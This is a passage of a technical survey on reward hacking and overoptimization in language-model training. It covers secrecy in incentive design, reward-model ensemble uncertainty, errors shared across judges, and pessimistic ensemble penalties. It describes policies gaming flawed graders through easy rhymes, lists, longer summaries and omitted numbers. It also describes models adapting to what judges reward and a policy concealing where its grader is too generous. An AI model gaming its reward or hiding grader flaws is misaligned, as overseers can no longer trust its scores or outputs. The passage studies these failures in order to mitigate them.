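*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) reviews Blackwell's classic 1953 result on comparing signals. When there are finitely many possibilities, one signal is at least as good as another for every decision made by a single agent exactly when the other is a garbled version of it, meaning a copy with noise added. A note that always names the right judge is therefore at least as useful as one that names the wrong judge a tenth of the time, whatever the reader wants to achieve.

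But this guarantee covers only the reader's own payoff. Suppose a policy can write either a good goldfish poem, with a quality of 3, or a string of easy rhymes, with a quality of 1. One of two equally likely judges will score it. The careful judge scores both at their true quality, while the rhyme-loving judge gives the poem 3 and the rhymes 4. A policy that maximizes its expected score without being told the judge will write the poem, because the rhymes would score only 2.5 on average. If the developer names the judge, the policy will write rhymes for the rhyme lover. Its average score rises from 3 to 3.5, but the average quality falls from 3 to 2. A policy that maximizes quality would write the poem either way.

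Giving several people the same information can even leave all of them worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the opposite colour and each earns $3 on average. When both know it, both name it and earn only $2 each.

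Extra information cannot hurt a team whose members have identical interests. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information never hurts the player who receives it and so never helps the opponent. A policy that wants a high score is somewhere between a teammate and an opponent, so whether to inform it depends on the details.

### Hiding the weights

Bentham made a case for secrecy in 1830, arguing that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) collects more recent examples. The main ranking of US law schools uses a published formula, and schools have cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. Bevan and Hood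 proposed in 2004 that assessment in England's National Health Service be made more random, after organizations there had gamed published indicators.

Ederer and colleagues point out that this argument leaves out the burden an unpredictable assessment places on people who dislike risk. Whoever imposes the assessment may have to compensate them. The researchers model the trade-off between this burden and the reduction in gaming.

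A principal hires an agent for a job with two tasks. The principal sees a noisy measure of the effort on each task, x₁ and x₂, but not the efforts themselves. One task is easier for the agent, and only the agent knows which. If e is the effort on the easy task and e′ the effort on the hard one, the agent's cost is ½(e + λe′)², with λ above 1. The principal wants balanced work and receives a benefit of

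$$\frac{\delta \min(e, e') + \max(e, e')}{\delta + 1}$$

where a larger δ means that the neglected task matters more. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure.

If the principal publishes equal rates, the agent works only on the easy task. To make an agent willing to do both, the principal would have to pay λ times as much for the hard task, but doesn't know which task is hard. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't solve this, because an agent can choose the one with the higher rate for the easy task and work only on that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

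Now suppose the principal announces that a coin flip will decide which measure earns the rate β and which earns only kβ, where k is between −1 and 1. The agent knows both formulas but has to do the work before learning which one applies. A risk-averse agent will hedge by working on both tasks. If r is the agent's aversion to risk, and as long as both efforts are positive, the difference between them is

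$$e - e' = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)} \log\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}$$

When λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, an agent with r = 4 puts effort of 0.23 into the easy task and 0.19 into the hard one. At r = 1, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. Below about r = 0.4, the agent puts no effort into the hard task.

The agent bears two kinds of risk under this scheme. Unless the efforts are equal, pay depends on the coin flip. Unequal rates also average out less of the measurement noise. With k = 0, all the noise in one measure affects pay, while half the rate on each of two independent measures would halve the variance. The principal has to raise the fixed sum to cover both risks, or the agent will turn down the job.

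Hiding the weights is worthwhile only if the agent privately knows which task is easier and is risk-averse enough to hedge, and the principal's need for balance outweighs the difference in cost between the tasks (δ > λ). If any of these conditions fails, some contract with published weights does better. For example, a principal who knows which task is hard can pay more for it. When all three hold, hiding the weights can do better than publishing them, but it doesn't always. If balance matters enough and the tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, a well-designed coin flip earns the principal almost as much as knowing the agent's type would.

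The result also depends on the restriction to linear pay. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the principal could use arbitrarily complex formulas, some published contract would give the agent the same incentives as the coin flip at a lower cost. They defend the restriction by arguing that people find complex contracts hard to understand.

### Announcing only an average

*Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) describes a different way to profit from secrecy, which works best on people who don't mind risk. A firm has two divisions of equal size and offers a bonus to employees who meet a target. Each target met is worth 1 to the firm. A bonus of 1 costs the firm 1 in Division 0 but only ¼ in Division 1, because of differences in taxes and administration. Effort a has an effort cost of a²/2 for the employee, so an employee's best choice of a equals the bonus they expect.

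With full disclosure, the firm chooses each division's bonus x separately. It maximizes x(1 − x) in Division 0 by setting x = ½, and x(1 − x/4) in Division 1 by setting x = 2. Its average payoff per employee is 5/8. Alternatively, it can truthfully tell everyone that the average bonus is 2, then pay 0 in Division 0 and 4 in Division 1. Everyone then makes an effort of 2, and the firm earns an average of 1 per employee.

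| What employees believe | Division 0: bonus and effort | Division 1: bonus and effort | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own division's true bonus | ½ and ½ | 2 and 2 | 5/8 |
| Only that the average bonus is 2 | 0 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| The true bonuses behind that average | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 |

(Haupt and Hitzig also treat effort as the probability of meeting the target, which cannot be 2. Making effort four times as costly fixes this and divides every payoff by four, so the comparison stands.)

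The firm gains by separating the bonus that motivates employees from the bonus they receive. Employees in Division 0 work four times as hard as they would under full disclosure, for a bonus none of them will get. The firm spends its whole bonus budget in Division 1, where bonuses are cheap. The scheme is fragile because, as the last row of the table shows, the firm earns less than it would under full disclosure if employees work out that the bonus depends on their division.

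When Haupt and Hitzig make the employees risk-averse, the firm's gain from secrecy nearly disappears, and its payoff is about 0.60 with secrecy and 0.58 with disclosure. They also prove that the gain shrinks to zero as risk aversion grows. In the coin-flip model, by contrast, secrecy works because of risk aversion.

Secrecy can also waste useful information. Haupt and Hitzig apply their model to a ride-hailing company whose drivers work at times of either high or low demand. If the two groups of drivers differ only in how much the company earns per ride, the company does best to tell each group its own pay rate, so that drivers whose rides are worth more put in more effort.

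### Secrecy as an excuse

The people who design a measure often also decide whether to keep it secret, and they may have reasons for secrecy besides preventing gaming. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that designers can use secrecy to hide bias or a lack of effort. The paper is about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job.

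According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only when the measure is loosely tied to what matters, people can change what it measures, the change is worth the effort, and making it does not make them more deserving. A charity that wants staff devoted to community service can safely announce that it hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, because hardly anyone would do that just to get the job. A rule requiring only ten hours in total is easy to game, but it is a poor measure of devotion even if nobody games it. They conclude that gaming is usually a weak reason for hiding very good or very bad measures. The concern can be real for measures of middling quality, and they accept that a secret, gameable measure is sometimes the best society can do.

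Cofone and Strandburg's presumption that an accurate measure is hard to game is less convincing for reward models. A reward model's error rate on ordinary answers may be a poor predictor of its error rate on the answers a policy produces later in training, when Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Cofone and Strandburg do allow for such exceptions. For example, if police identify gang members by who visits a certain hideout, their measure is accurate until the gang learns of it and moves.

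A measure can be hidden from the people it is used to judge and still be shown to others. Cofone and Strandburg suggest publishing error rates and giving the sensitive details to independent auditors, expert agencies or courts. Similarly, a developer could keep a grading rubric out of the policy's input but give outside evaluators the rubric, the reward model and a list of its known failures. The risk of gaming is not a reason to withhold these from evaluators. Auditors can also have conflicts of interest, so Cofone and Strandburg recommend considering who funds them. With language models, there is also a risk that a published audit will end up in the text used to train later models.

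### How well the analogy fits

The agents in these economic models are people, who have their own goals and learn about a measure from what others disclose. A training algorithm has no goals and can exploit a measure's flaws without being told about them. If the judge overrates rhyme, rhyming poems will tend to score above their group's average, and the policy will drift towards rhyme even if nobody knows about the flaw. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization even though they gave their policies no description of the proxy's errors.

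Secrecy can still matter for flaws that sampling rarely reaches. If an odd string of words triggers a high score but appears in only one in a billion outputs, the policy may never produce it during training unless its input contains a hint.

Repetition also weakens the analogy. The employees in the bonus example choose their effort once and believe the announcement. A policy in training receives a score for every output and is updated on those scores regardless of the announcement. If its input revealed which division it was in, training would push it towards the last row of the table, where the firm earns nothing.

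Risk aversion is usually missing as well. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward, and the expected reward under the coin flip is

$$\tfrac12(\beta x_1 + k\beta x_2) + \tfrac12(\beta x_2 + k\beta x_1) = \tfrac{\beta(1+k)}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$$

This is the same as publishing equal rates, which leads the agent to work only on the easy task. The coin flip only adds noise to the updates. If withholding grading criteria at random helps in training, the benefit must come from something other than hedging.

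Secrecy helped in the example with two judges because easy rhymes scored worse on average than the honest poem. But a developer could get the same protection openly by averaging the judges' scores. A developer could also encourage balanced work with a nonlinear formula, such as setting the reward to the lower of the two measures. Unlike a human worker, a policy won't refuse the job because the formula is too complicated.

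The analogy fits better when the policy is capable enough to model its judge. Such a policy can read a description of the judge, predict what it would overrate and write that without further training. It may also have private information about which shortcuts it can take easily, like the agent who knows which task is easier. Researchers have found frontier models that adapt their behaviour to what they expect their judge to reward. But hiding the judge's weaknesses from such a policy will achieve little if the policy can infer them from the task.

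Such a policy may have information about the measure that its developer lacks. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models when an agent would tell its evaluator about a useful metric that the evaluator had never considered. In the model, the evaluator always benefits from learning of the metric. The agent gains by revealing metrics that identify the most costly tasks, which then earn higher pay, and by concealing metrics that identify the cheapest. By the same reasoning, a policy that maximizes its score would gain by reporting where its grader is too harsh, but not where it is too generous.

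## Whether disagreement between reward models reveals their errors

Making a reward pessimistic, asking a clarifying question and requesting more labels all require an estimate of how uncertain a score is. A single reward model fitted to human comparisons doesn't provide one. The common remedy is to collect several scores for the same output and treat their spread, called ensemble disagreement, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This spread is worth passing to the policy optimizer only if it tends to be large where the scores are wrong.

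### How to estimate the uncertainty

The most direct method is to train several complete reward models that differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes in the sample of comparisons they learn from. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well, so the models should give similar scores to poems like those in the data but may differ on a palindrome if the data contain none. Five complete models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one, so researchers have looked for methods in which the models share most of the network.

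*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, covers four of these. One freezes the language model and uses it only to convert each prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Twenty small networks, called heads, each turn the embedding into a score. The reward is the average of the twenty scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. All the heads are trained on the same comparisons, so to stop them from becoming too alike, an extra term in the training loss keeps each one near its own random starting weights.

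Another method gives each of eight ensemble members its own LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the layers of the shared model. The members can then differ in the embedding as well as in how they score it.

Dropout needs only one trained model. It sets randomly chosen entries of the embedding to zero, and doing this twenty times gives twenty slightly different scores. The ETH researchers apply it to models trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which fits a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's implied reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability, plus a constant for each prompt.

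A Bayesian last layer uses no ensemble at all. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries of the embedding z, and the method calculates how precisely the data determine the weights. In the simplified version that the researchers tested, the uncertainty is

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer, and λ is the strength of the prior. Suppose the embedding has just two entries, one for rhyme and one for palindromes, and λ is 1. The data contain 99 comparisons between poems that differ by one unit of rhyme and not at all in the other entry. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so one unit of rhyme has an uncertainty of 0.1 and one unit of palindrome has an uncertainty of 1.

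This formula doesn't include the labels, so the uncertainty would still be 0.1 if the annotators had all chosen the rhyming poem out of haste. It reflects how much data there is, not whether the data are right. The uncertainty also depends on the embedding. If the language model gives palindromes almost the same embedding as ordinary poems, the palindromes will get the same low uncertainty.

Methods that measure the spread of scores must also account for each reward model's arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If one member of an ensemble scores two poems 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 2.8 for each poem, even though both members rate the first poem one point higher than the second. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that the uncertainty of a single answer's reward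 is therefore ill-defined when the only data are comparisons.

The ETH researchers reduce this problem in their ensembles with a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero. Xu and colleagues avoid it by training a model that takes two answers and estimates the gap between their scores. These gaps are enough for an algorithm like GRPO, because an answer's score minus its group's average equals the average of its gaps to the group's members.

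### A comparison on fixed answers

The ETH researchers trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Some started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods took a lot of compute.

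Each method puts an interval around an answer's reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. To rank the methods, the researchers combined accuracy and confidence in one score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

Here w is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share on which it is confident and correct, and CF the share on which it is confident and wrong. A model that is right on 80% of pairs, with CT at 50% and CF at 5%, scores 0.46. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about every pair still scores 0.40, although its confidence gives no information about which rankings are correct. A high score can therefore come mostly from accuracy.

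The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that rely on a frozen language model did well when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, but from plain Qwen 3 they did worse than the adapters and dropout. Most earlier studies used general-purpose starting models, and the researchers conclude that most of those studies could have done better. Starting from Skywork-Reward-V2 also improved plain accuracy, so it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from better uncertainty estimates.

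The scores improved less and less as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in larger models. As size increased, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident errors fell. The calibration results are less clear-cut, because the 0.6-billion-parameter models, which mostly gave probabilities near 50%, were also slightly overconfident on the pairs where they gave a more definite answer.

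Calibration was reasonable overall, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies typically within 10 percentage points. But good calibration isn't enough to identify which scores to distrust. A model that gives every prediction a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

The researchers left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates separately from the complications of policy training. The answers in RewardBench are fixed, so the results don't show whether uncertainty rises on answers that a policy finds by optimizing against the reward model.

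### Errors that every judge shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that disagreement has a limit that no better estimation method can remove. They consider a panel of J judges, which may be reward models or language models that give scores. Judge j's score for answer y is

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

where q is the answer's true quality, b_j is a constant that the judge adds to every answer to the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Only e_j can change which answer wins.

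Suppose all the judges' errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of the panel's average score then has a variance of σ²/J_eff, where

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

is the effective number of judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones. A hundred such judges are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab cite a finding by Kohli that nine frontier models from seven families, acting as a panel of judges, amounted to about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

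If the judges' constants are equal, their expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The expected disagreement between the judges and the variance of their average's error always add up to σ², the variance of a single judge's error. As the judges' errors become more correlated, the average gets less accurate and the disagreement gets smaller.

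| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Variance of the average's error (σ² = 1) | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

The part of the error that all judges share is the common-mode error, and Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot identify it. Take any function h(x,y) that averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

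$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j$$

Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal errors they all share, and neither does any other statistic calculated from their scores alone. For example, suppose five reward models all give a rhyming poem 4 and a free-verse poem 3. The rhyming poem may really be one point better, with no model in error. Or the poems may be equally good, at 3.5 each, with every model overrating rhyme by half a point and underrating free verse by the same amount. The scores are identical in both cases, so adding more models of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. That requires either evidence from outside this group of models or an assumption about the form that shared errors take.

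Disagreement may still be useful despite the proof. The simplest version of the model assumes that shared and individual errors are independent, so disagreement about an answer carries no information about its shared error. In real reward models, both kinds of error may well be larger on unfamiliar answers, so disagreement could be a rough sign that an answer is unfamiliar. It is least likely to help with errors that come from the training data. If the annotators favoured long answers, every reward model will have learned to favour them from plenty of examples, so the reward models will agree.

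### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the trained policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They average n reward models drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs with different random seeds. Let r̄ be the average of infinitely many such models, and consider the policy that is optimal for the n-model average with a KL penalty. They prove that this policy's expected gold reward approaches that of the policy that is optimal for r̄, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

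A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if r̄ equals the gold reward. For that to hold, the reward models must be unbiased, meaning that their errors on each answer cancel out across training runs. The errors are unlikely to cancel when the runs start from the same pretrained model and use the same comparisons. If each run learns to overrate rhyme by about a point, so does r̄, and using a thousand runs will only bring the policy closer to the one that best exploits the mistake.

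Even without bias, the guarantee can be very weak. The proof first bounds the loss in gold reward by the typical difference between two reward functions on the reference model's outputs, multiplied by a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward and β is the KL coefficient. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 5 × 10¹⁸. The constant can be this large because a reward function may be accurate on nearly everything the reference model writes but badly wrong on a rare answer, which optimization then makes common. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles experimentally.

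### Searching for the judges' mistakes

A small error in the average score matters more when an optimizer has many answers to choose from. Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest case, in which a model writes K answers and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. Let z_k be the error in the average score of answer k, and suppose its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive t,

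$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \sqrt{2 v \log K}$$

Apart from the judges' constants, the panel therefore overrates its chosen answer by at most this amount on average. The chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best of the K answers by at most twice this amount on average.

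With 32 answers and σ = 1, the bound on overrating is 2.63 for a single judge, 2.04 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.87 for a hundred such judges. Five independent judges would lower it to 1.18. Going from five correlated judges to a hundred allows a search over 61 answers instead of 32 while keeping the bound at 2.04.

This result doesn't explain why gold reward falls under heavy optimization. It also holds for independent, normally distributed noise, and in Gao and colleagues' argument gold reward never falls under such noise. The bound also assumes that the errors are equally well behaved however the answers were found. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches guided by earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred and bounded in the same way at every step. They note that this condition can fail during policy training, because the policy's outputs may shift to where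 the judges are less reliable.

To measure the errors that real judges share, researchers need an outside estimate of quality as a reference. If the reference is noisy, subtracting it from every judge's score adds the same noise to all the measured errors, and that noise looks like a shared error. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the true variance of the panel's error was 0.625, but measuring it against a single reference with a noise variance of 1 gave 1.63. Using two references with independent noise gave the correct value.

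However, independent references are hard to find. Two reward models from different families, both outside the panel, gave scores with a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so at least one of the models was a poor guide to quality there.

Afrin and Shihab examined panels drawn from five reward models in three families. A panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent reward models, though noise in the single reference may have made the models look more alike than they were. When choosing among 32 answers, four reward models overrated their choice less than one did. The overrating fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for answers written by one model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for answers written by another. The choices themselves improved less, with the shortfall from the best available answer falling only from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72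 to 1.45, respectively.

Another test used mathematics problems with known answers, so the reference was not in doubt. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of them. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the best single judge. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average gave correct answers for 13. CARE, which tries to infer shared errors from the scores by making assumptions about their structure, gave correct answers for 11.

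None of these rules differed reliably from the plain average. The panel of five chose correctly on a larger share of problems than a typical single judge, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Even so, the plain average missed the correct answer in 32 of the 44 problems that had one.

### Informing the supervisor instead of the optimizer

Uncertainty estimates can also go to whoever supplies the labels. The optimizer still receives ordinary scores, but the supervisor can spend a limited labeling budget on the outputs where a new label is most likely to change the score. This approach, called active learning, adds outside evidence that the scores from a panel of reward models lack.

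An early attempt to use a language reward model's uncertainty to choose its training data failed. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, starting from a language model with 417 million parameters. Their algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and revealed the human label for the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried choosing the comparison the ensemble members disagreed on most, the one with a predicted probability closest to 50%, and one based on the scores of a randomly chosen member. None of these methods did significantly better than choosing at random.

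To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth and used it to label data for new ensembles. This let them compare the ensembles' disagreement with their error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, even though the ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that shared pretraining limits how much reward models differ. Gleave and Irving also noted that people's choices between some summaries are close to a coin flip, so an algorithm that selects pairs with probabilities near 50% wastes labels on them.

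Afrin and Shihab ran a small pilot with a newer model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one version with DPO on the prompts where the judges disagreed most and another on randomly chosen prompts. A separate judge scored the first version higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three pairs of training runs. The 95% interval for the average difference, from −0.023 to 0.069, is too wide to show either a benefit or its absence. In both versions, the preference labels came from the average of the same judges whose disagreement had guided the selection, so the labels couldn't correct an error that those judges shared.

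Methods that add a stronger judge have had better results. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against the average of three reward models with separate adapters and saved the answers it produced during training. They kept the half on which the reward models disagreed most, and then the half of those whose gradients suggested the most influence on the policy's performance. GPT-4 rated these answers from 1 to 5. The researchers refitted the reward models to the new ratings and trained the policy again. Because the answers came from the policy's own training, the new ratings covered the kinds of answers that optimization had led it to produce.

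A larger reward model then scored the policies' helpfulness. With reward models of 2 billion parameters, ordinary PPO reached 0.62, refitting on a random quarter of the answers with GPT-4's labels reached 0.69, and the full method reached 0.83. Penalizing the variance reached only 0.56. With reward models of 7 billion parameters, the penalty did better than PPO, at 0.73 against 0.64, but the full method reached 0.91. The comparison with the penalty is uneven because the penalty used no new labels from GPT-4. The comparison with random selection is fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement either, because the full method also selected answers by gradient. Removing either criterion lowered performance.

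Xu and colleagues send uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge during training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, using fewer than 7,000 human comparisons. Its uncertainty is estimated with a method related to the Bayesian last layer and grows with a pair's distance from the training data. The model may therefore be more uncertain about two palindromes, if it has seen few of them, than about two familiar poems of similar quality. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decides which answer is better, and its decision replaces the first model's estimate of the gap between them.

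The researchers compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They used RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores good content above attractive style.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, most uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, most uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
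| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.3 of the 5 points that sending all of them would have gained. Uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, but with about nine minutes of computing, selecting pairs by uncertainty still scored 90.6%, compared with 89.1% for selecting them at random.

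The benefit for policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each, and tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The original model won 24.5% of its comparisons, and training with the reward model alone raised this to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%. Sending about as many random pairs gave 28.5%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, selecting pairs by uncertainty did better than selecting them randomly at two of the three thresholds.

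Selecting pairs by uncertainty misses the errors a reward model makes when its uncertainty is low. When 44% of the RM-Bench pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, the combined system was 6 points less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 alone, and 14 points less accurate on the hardest pairs. The reward model's uncertainty was low on the remaining pairs, and raising the threshold would have left more pairs unchecked. To find such errors, a supervisor also has to check some low-uncertainty answers, for example by sending a random sample to a stronger judge or a person.

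## Language-model experiments that penalize reward uncertainty

Sending answers with uncertain rewards to a stronger judge adds new information, but every judgment requires money or computing time. Lowering the rewards of those answers requires less of either and leaves the rest of the training loop unchanged. Since 2023, several groups have tested whether language models trained with this penalty reach a higher gold reward. Some found that the penalty ended overoptimization and others found hardly any gain, partly because they compared it with different baselines.

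### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward method with openly available models. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This gold model compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data the researchers flipped a quarter of its labels. They then trained five proxy reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. In the main experiments, each proxy had only 44 million parameters. The proxies differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

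In best-of-n sampling, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score across the ensemble, or the highest mean minus half the variance, ended overoptimization. The plain mean did so only when the labels had no noise. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were higher than those of single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. This comparison favours the ensembles because overoptimization had already lowered the single models' scores by then, so a developer who stopped the search earlier would have gained less from an ensemble.

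In PPO, taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalizing their variance slowed the fall in gold score but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then ended with a clearly lower gold score. At every coefficient Coste and colleagues tried, the two pessimistic rules did at least as well as the average single model. With the ensemble, PPO therefore needed a much smaller KL penalty but still needed one, which matters because some developers now train without it.

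In best-of-n sampling, a variance weight of 0.5 worked best, though other values also worked. Hahami and colleagues would set this weight to 1/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient. When β is 0.01, that gives a weight of 50, a hundred times as large.

The pessimistic ensemble rules still beat a single reward model when the proxy reward models were scaled up to 1.3 billion parameters each, nearly the size of the policy.

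### Ensembles from separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using comparisons made by people. To see how much shared pretraining matters, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs and ensembles whose members shared a run and differed only in fine-tuning.

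The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores diverged on the answers that optimization favoured. When scoring 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored one another's top answers highly, while those from other runs gave them much lower scores.

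This is to be expected if many of the errors come from how the pretrained model represents text. Suppose one pretraining run produces a network that gives long poems and good poems similar embeddings. Every reward model fine-tuned from that network will tend to confuse the two, whatever its fine-tuning seed, but a network from another pretraining run may give them distinct embeddings.

In best-of-n sampling on the summarization task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members shared pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average helped slightly with small reward models on this task, but the plain average was usually the best or close to it, and using the minimum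 score was generally worse. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging members that made different mistakes, and penalizing their disagreement added little.

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues compared methods at equal KL distance from the starting policy. They trained policies close to convergence at several KL coefficients and plotted each policy's reward against its distance. Coste and colleagues had instead followed single runs over time, but a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its current distance. At a given distance, ensembles with separate pretraining gave higher rewards than single models or ensembles with shared pretraining. Their rewards also fell least often as optimization continued, dropping only when the reward models had 220 million parameters.

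Some hacks survived even in the ensembles with separate pretraining. The researchers identified five by hand, including these:

- On requests for help, about half of the policy's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

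In these tests the ensemble averaged its members' scores. Only three of the five members led to lists at that rate when used alone, so using the lowest score instead might have done better there. It probably would not have prevented the longer summaries, because summaries also grew substantially longer with individual members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well where the data barely settle a choice, but that far from the data all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

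### One penalty for the whole policy

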